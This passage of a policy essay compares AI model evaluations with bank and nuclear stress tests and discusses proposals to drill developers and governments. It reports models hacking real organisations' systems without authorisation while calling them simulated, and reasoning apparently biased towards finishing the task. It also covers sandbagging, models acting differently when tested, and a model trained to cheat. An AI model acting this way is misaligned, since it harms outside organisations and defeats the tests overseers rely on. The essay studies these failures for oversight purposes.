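The testers who attack British banks under CBEST also work on real systems, but the banks know about the programme and take part in it, whereas the organisations in these incidents had not agreed to take part. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, as Anthropic says. But a sealed test environment contains fewer of the people, websites and companies that a model would encounter in use, so the model may be more likely to treat it as fake.

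Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected the test to the internet. A government tester therefore faces the same trade-off between realism and safety.

### What a model does when it treats the world as fake

Researchers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model might behave better when it recognises a test. In the 2026 incidents, however, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it harmed real systems.

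In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that account and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Between the two statements, its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted the model from various points in the transcript. Stronger evidence that its environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

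The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies, which were not given the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When questioned afterwards, the original model was more likely to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. These results suggest that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task, though no one can read its beliefs directly.

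Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model first decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually carried on when researchers reran it.

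Anthropic next built a simulated version of the exercise in which the task could not be completed within the rules. Another AI system, acting as an automated auditor, simulated the surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Each model went through 150 runs. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people or companies as bots or actors.

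The models were right, since this version was a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how well the percentages reflect real use. As a hypothetical example, if both models treated the situation as fake in 90 percent of test runs but in only 1 percent of real situations, the test could be misleading in either direction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm when it treats the situation as fake | 90% | 0% |
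| Harm when it treats the situation as real | 0% | 20% |
| Harm in the test | 81% | 2% |
| Harm in use | 0.9% | 19.8% |

Model A looks far more dangerous in the test, but Model B does about 20 times as much harm in use. The 1 percent figure may also be too low. Anthropic points out that much of its training takes place in simulations, so its models may tend to treat a situation as a simulation when unsure.

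A bank that games a stress test has to change its portfolio beforehand, and supervisors can see the change. An AI model can respond to cues during the test and act differently elsewhere, without any change for an inspector to find.

A developer can still prepare a model for a test, somewhat as a bank prepares for a stress test. Cotra, who works with METR, notes that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the model to game them. However, researchers can rewind a model to the moment before a decision, change one fact and run it again, which bank supervisors can't do with a bank's managers. Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs that activity inside the models didn't match the models' written reasoning, but found only weak evidence.

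### No common unit and no long record

The Federal Reserve can add up the projected losses of 32 banks because it measures them all in dollars. Model evaluations have no common unit. They produce percentages of harmful runs, task lengths and scores on scales that each tester invents. METR, for example, grades incidents by how far an agent went beyond its instructions and how deceptive it was. These measures can be useful separately, but nobody knows how many points of deceptiveness equal a given amount of harm, or how much worse a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

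Nor can testers easily turn a percentage of runs into an expected number of accidents. Anthropic doesn't know how often its models will meet an impossible task with unclear permissions in ordinary use. A clean result leaves a gap as well. If a model does serious harm once in 1,000 runs, a test of 150 runs will probably show nothing:

0.999^150 = 86 percent

The same model would do serious harm about 100 times in 100,000 real tasks.

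Bank models also draw on decades of data on defaults. Anthropic published its practice version of a misalignment risk report only in October 2025. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". So far there has been no catastrophe against which to check that judgement or later ones.

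The models change too quickly for evaluators to build up a record on any one of them. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it didn't apply to the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion even for the models it covered. Efforts to apply a common test to several companies have barely begun. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a roughly month-long pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

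### Testing without a history of disasters

Nuclear regulators also lack a long record of disasters, since only a few reactors have ever melted down. European regulators still ran stress tests, in which they had operators assume the loss of one defence after another, however unlikely. An AI tester could similarly assume that a model is trying to cause harm and then remove its safeguards one at a time. The result would show what the company depends on, and the tester would not need to estimate how likely the model is to turn harmful.

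The comparison is limited because a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested, whereas a doorway in a nuclear plant stays at the same height after the inspectors leave. If a tester asked a model to attack the safeguards and it performed below its ability, the safeguards would look stronger than they were.

Researchers can partly make up for the missing record by creating failures on purpose. Anthropic trained a variant of its Opus 4.8 model to cheat on tasks, then put it in a simulation based on another company's incident. The variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so. This shows that the test can catch at least one kind of bad model, which the ordinary models' results alone would not show. But a model trained to cheat may be easier to catch than one that has gone wrong in a way nobody intended.

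To address the missing record, Cotra wants to produce more evidence before arguing about who should verify it. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about risk, test them and publish as much of the data as possible, so that other companies can repeat the work and scientists can judge the evaluators. Later testers could also draw on this shared record of results, though companies would have to release information they now redact to protect their lead.

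Rapid turnover of models is less of a problem when a test is easy to repeat. Anthropic ran the same simulated exercise on eight models, whereas the Federal Reserve tests each of the largest banks once a year. Anthropic now includes three scenarios based on the summer's incidents in its standard testing before release. But automated repetition won't produce a scenario that nobody has thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

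## Proposals to stress test AI developers and governments

A model evaluation doesn't show whether the model's developer could cope in an emergency. Thieves might copy the model, one of its agents might damage other organisations' systems, or users might discover a dangerous ability after its release. The outcome would then depend on who noticed, who had the authority to act and how long they took. A slow response is a realistic worry, because Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in 2026 and no one at the company noticed at the time.

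### Why a developer might not test itself

Van Loo suggests that an industry may need mandatory stress tests if a failure could do great harm to society and much of that harm would fall on people outside the business. He applies these criteria to cybersecurity. In 2021 hackers shut down the Colonial pipeline, which supplies 45 percent of the fuel on the US East Coast, and disrupted transport for people who had no say in the company's defences. He doesn't discuss frontier AI, but it seems to meet both criteria.

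Suppose a yearly drill costs a developer $2 million and cuts the annual chance of a serious theft from 2 percent to 1 percent. A theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $1 billion.

Benefit to the developer: 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million

Benefit to everyone: 0.01 × $1.1 billion = $11 million

The drill's benefits to society well exceed its cost, but a developer that counts only its own losses won't hold it. Toyota, by contrast, began stockpiling chips after an earthquake cut off its supplier in 2011, and it then coped with the pandemic's shortages better than most carmakers. It didn't have to be ordered to prepare, because a chip shortage hurts the carmaker itself.

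Van Loo accepts that companies already have reasons to keep hackers out, and that regulators might demand too many tests because they can't easily tell when those reasons are strong enough. But he argues that strong incentives haven't always prevented misconduct, and that a government programme could spread the cost of writing good scenarios over many firms.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to evaluate those models, test them against attack and report serious incidents. A code of practice finalised in July 2025 gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach, such as theft of a model's weights (the files that contain a trained model). However, Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the Act largely excludes tools a company builds only for its own use, even though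 developers often use their most capable models internally first.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers the internal use of AI models. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers how they would respond to a critical incident. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights counts as critical only if it leads to death or injury, so this rule doesn't require developers to report a theft that caused neither. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report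 incidents.

None of these laws requires developers to rehearse an emergency under time pressure. The European requirement to test models against attack comes closest to a stress test, but it covers the model and not the organisation. A reporting deadline does apply to the organisation, but nobody learns whether a company can meet it until a real incident occurs.

### What bank tests suggest

In the study for Microsoft's series on AI evaluation, Judge stresses that regulators could report the results of the 2009 bank test candidly because the Treasury had money ready for weak banks. If an AI regulator announced that a developer couldn't protect its models, it would tell thieves which developer to target, and it would have no equivalent of the Treasury's money to fix the weakness. The regulator would probably need the power to order repairs before publishing any results.

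The regulators of 2009 could also base their scenario on a real crisis. An AI regulator could use a more severe version of the 2026 break-ins, which would be harder for a developer to dismiss than an invented catastrophe. Judge adds that the tests banks run for themselves give supervisors separate evidence of how well the banks manage risk. A developer could likewise write and run its own scenario, and the regulator could treat a very mild one as evidence of poor risk management.

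Microsoft's overview of the series that Judge contributed to compares eight fields. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict tests before use, which give strong assurance but are slow to adapt. In banking and cybersecurity, where the tested body constantly interacts with its surroundings, regulators may use tests more to learn about risk than to trigger enforcement. This description fits exploratory tests well, but not the Federal Reserve's annual test, which helps set banks' capital requirements. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in tests that carry no penalty. The overview's warning that early design choices are hard to undo has better support, since the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never re-estimated the default model it had written into a public rule.

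### An early-warning system with safety buffers

Mehta makes the most detailed proposal, which covers the AI systems that developers use internally. It is "macro-prudential", meaning it deals with risks that build up across a whole industry as well as inside one firm. One layer of the proposal is for reporting dangers and the other is for setting safety requirements.

In the first layer, developers' evaluation teams, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators report four kinds of problem to a government coordinator: abilities that could help with hacking, weapons or manipulation; signs that a model is escaping control; security breaches; and hidden faults in a model's aims or training. The coordinator judges how serious each report is and sends it to one of four groups of defenders, who deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or stolen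 and sabotaged models. Each group has a plan ready, such as isolating a network, withdrawing access or alerting the National Security Council.

The coordinator can also see patterns that no single developer can. If the same trick for evading safeguards works at two companies in one week, each company sees only its own case. The coordinator can ask whether the two share a cloud provider, a base model or a source of training data and, if they do, warn everyone else who uses it.

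Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, should receive the reports, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should do the technical work. Neither agency can force developers to report incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The second layer scores each model in three ways. Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if the model went wrong:

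ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 scores 8. If the developer connects the model to more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its score rises to 40. Mehta would set a minimum for reach so that a powerful model in a sealed environment never counts as harmless.

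Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how much time experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. In this example the access weights are Mehta's own placeholders, and the other figures are invented:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff, with full access | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 300 |
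| Outsiders, with an ordinary user's access | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 |

Only 400 of the 1,500 hours count. If the developer gave the outsiders full access, all 500 of their hours would count and the total would double to 800 without more testing. The formula therefore encourages developers to grant that access.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could still score close to 1.

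A developer whose model has a high ECAR, few counted hours or a low ARS must accept tighter controls, such as fewer tools for the model, slower deployment or more independent audits. The rules are strictest for developers whose failure would harm the whole industry. The rules also tighten when AI is advancing quickly and relax when progress slows, much as some bank capital rules tighten during credit booms and relax afterwards.

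ECAR's moving scale is a weakness in a system meant to detect risk building up across an industry, because if every developer's models become twice as autonomous, each model's autonomy figure stays the same. Mehta considers the scale appropriate. A separate index of how fast the industry is advancing would reflect part of the change, because it also counts benchmark results and tests for dangerous abilities.

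Developers could also try to lower their scores without making their models safer. Banks have done this with their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions. Under newer international rules, a bank can't use its own model to reduce the figure below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. Mehta wants standard tables for ECAR to serve as a similar floor.

Most of this system consists of reports and requirements. The part that resembles a stress test is a programme of exercises simulating events such as an insider stealing an internal agent, attackers tampering with a model's training, or several developers' models becoming more capable at once. The organisers would measure how long officials took to sort the reports, how long an intruder went unnoticed and how many developers adopted the remedy.

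### An illustrative test of a developer

The following test is an invented example.

**Body tested.** A developer runs an AI agent on its own servers for thousands of businesses, including hospitals.

**Scenario.** At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a small company emails to say the agent has broken into its systems. The same fault is causing agents to break into ten more organisations every hour.

The regulator holds the drill without notice. The developer's staff respond on a copy of its systems while outside experts play the victims and customers and time every step. The experts plant traces of 25 break-ins in the records beforehand, so they can tell whether the staff find them all. This is worth checking because Anthropic's first search for its own incidents missed one.

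The threshold for each task is a time limit, counted from the first email. The regulator runs the drill twice, and the second time the manager on duty doesn't answer the phone for four hours.

| Task | Limit | Manager answers | Manager doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Warn known victims and the government | 4 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Move hospitals to an older, safer model | 12 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
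| Find all 25 break-ins | 48 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |

A developer that fails the drill must fix the problems within 30 days and repeat the drill within 90. The regulator limits how many agents the developer may run until it passes.

**Publication.** The regulator publishes the times once the developer has fixed the problems, but keeps the technical details secret.

In the first run of the scenario, the developer misses one limit, and the agents break into about 10 more organisations before they stop. In the second, the developer misses all four limits, and the agents break into about 50 more. The unanswered phone call is a cliff edge, which the developer can remove cheaply by letting a second person stop the agents. Finding all the break-ins faster may take more staff or better records.

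A stolen model needs a different drill because switching off the developer's own copy doesn't affect the thief's. The developer can prevent the theft only while the files are still leaving. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the thief can send out a billion bits a second:

16 trillion / 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, the same theft takes about 18 days. The test could then require staff to notice and block a simulated theft before half the file has left.

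### What could play the part of capital

A bank's capital is in place before a crisis, supervisors can measure it, and it absorbs losses. An AI developer has no single reserve with all three properties.

The closest substitute may be the ability to withdraw a model quickly. A drill can measure how many hours withdrawal takes, and a fast withdrawal limits further harm. This works only while the developer controls every copy, so it doesn't help if the model has been stolen or if it is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer may also be unable to switch off a model that hospitals depend on without hurting patients, so it needs a tested replacement. Mehta would require developers to write plans for shutting models down, similar to the "living wills" that set out how to close a failing bank, partly because writing the plans reveals such dependencies in advance.

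Staff and computing power held in reserve would help a developer respond. If the developer has to search 480 million transcripts and can check 2 million an hour, the search takes ten days. Ten times the computing power would cut that to one day. The reserve is easy to measure, but managers will be tempted to use it for training or for paying customers, so a regulator would have to check that it was not in use.

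Insurance is the only one of these reserves designed to compensate victims. Mehta notes that investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, and that AI lacks such market signals. Insurance premiums might supply a few. But insurers would have very few past losses to base premiums on and would probably cap payouts, and no payout could recover a stolen model.

A commitment to pause development stops new risk from building up but doesn't deal with models already in use. The company that makes the commitment can also withdraw it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Mehta, the new policy replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports, which strengthens the case for formal shutdown plans. Anthropic had a reason for the change, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a bank can't abolish its own minimum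 capital ratio. For a pause to work like a capital requirement, a regulator would have to set the conditions that trigger it and apply them to every leading developer.

Even all four together would leave AI without a backstop like the one banks have. A central bank can lend in a panic after the banks' own defences have failed, but Mehta points out that governments have no comparable tool for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

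### Exercises for governments

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal simulation of an attack involving AI. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that more than 50 experts from the US government, foreign governments and companies spent four hours on it at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir. CISA did not reveal the scenario at the time, but its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* now offers scenarios from the agency's AI exercises for others to use. The exercises aimed to improve information sharing and find gaps in government and industry response plans.

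RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises in which participants play the cabinet-level committee of the US National Security Council. Their staffs present possible responses to an AI crisis, and the participants recommend one to the president. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A larger set of ten exercises involved 119 people, including senior officials. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, write that their scenario included a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

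European officials faced a harder political choice in three exercises that RAND's European arm developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in each of the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, the officials had to admit a failure of their own and damage a national champion.

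In the second round, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the government could no longer control the threat by pressuring one company. A government that had rehearsed only the first round might have concluded that the power to order a model's withdrawal was enough.

The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, which took time they could have spent responding. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Because they didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was, they couldn't decide what to protect first. They asked for agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, their own technical experts, a review of cyber defences and international arrangements that could take effect quickly. Shamir and colleagues note that governments could use public funding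 and contracts to get more information from developers.

Thresholds and reporting duties are easy enough to settle before a crisis, and a later exercise could time how quickly officials apply them. That exercise should also include some real ministers, since officials playing a cabinet can't show how the real cabinet would treat a company it had funded.

Van Loo suggests that financial exercises should also produce draft laws. In 2020 Congress had only days to write a $2.2 trillion economic package under heavy lobbying. An AI exercise could similarly produce a draft law on when the government may order a company to withdraw a model, which legislators could examine calmly before a crisis.

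### Objections

Mehta acknowledges that the scheme could give false assurance because the scores are rough estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to keep up, and ratios borrowed from banking might make the scheme look more rigorous than it is. Mehta proposes checking the scores in pilot exercises and revising them if they fail, which is convincing only if the organisers publish the failures. A timed drill is less prone to false assurance because it measures a developer's response directly, but passing shows only that the developer can handle one kind of emergency.

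Developers might also capture their regulator through lobbying or by offering its staff better-paid jobs. Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and in-house experts who can check what developers tell the regulator. Testers might be too lenient with developers who pay them. Before 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave far too many of them top ratings. A regulator could avoid this by charging all developers a fee and choosing the testers itself.

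A strong regulator brings the opposite risk, that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish companies it dislikes. Mehta proposes limiting what reports contain and how officials may use them, allowing appeals to the courts, and having the regulator's powers expire unless legislators renew them. Mehta accepts that these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it.

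The European exercises support the worry that governments lack expertise. However, an inspector doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to time how long a company takes to switch it off. Judging whether a replacement model is safe is much harder, but a regulator could get help from bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Test reports could help attackers if they reveal how a developer detects theft or which safeguards failed. Regulators can publish late and leave out the method, as they do for CBEST's simulated attacks on British banks. The public could still learn a good deal from published response times, which would help thieves very little.

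Smaller firms may struggle to afford tests that a large developer can easily pay for. Mehta would match the requirements to a developer's capabilities and reach, and offer grants and free compliance tools. A cut-off based on revenue, like California's, is simpler to apply but could exempt a small company with a very capable model. Thieves could do as much harm with that model as with a large developer's, so the company should at least have to take the theft drill.
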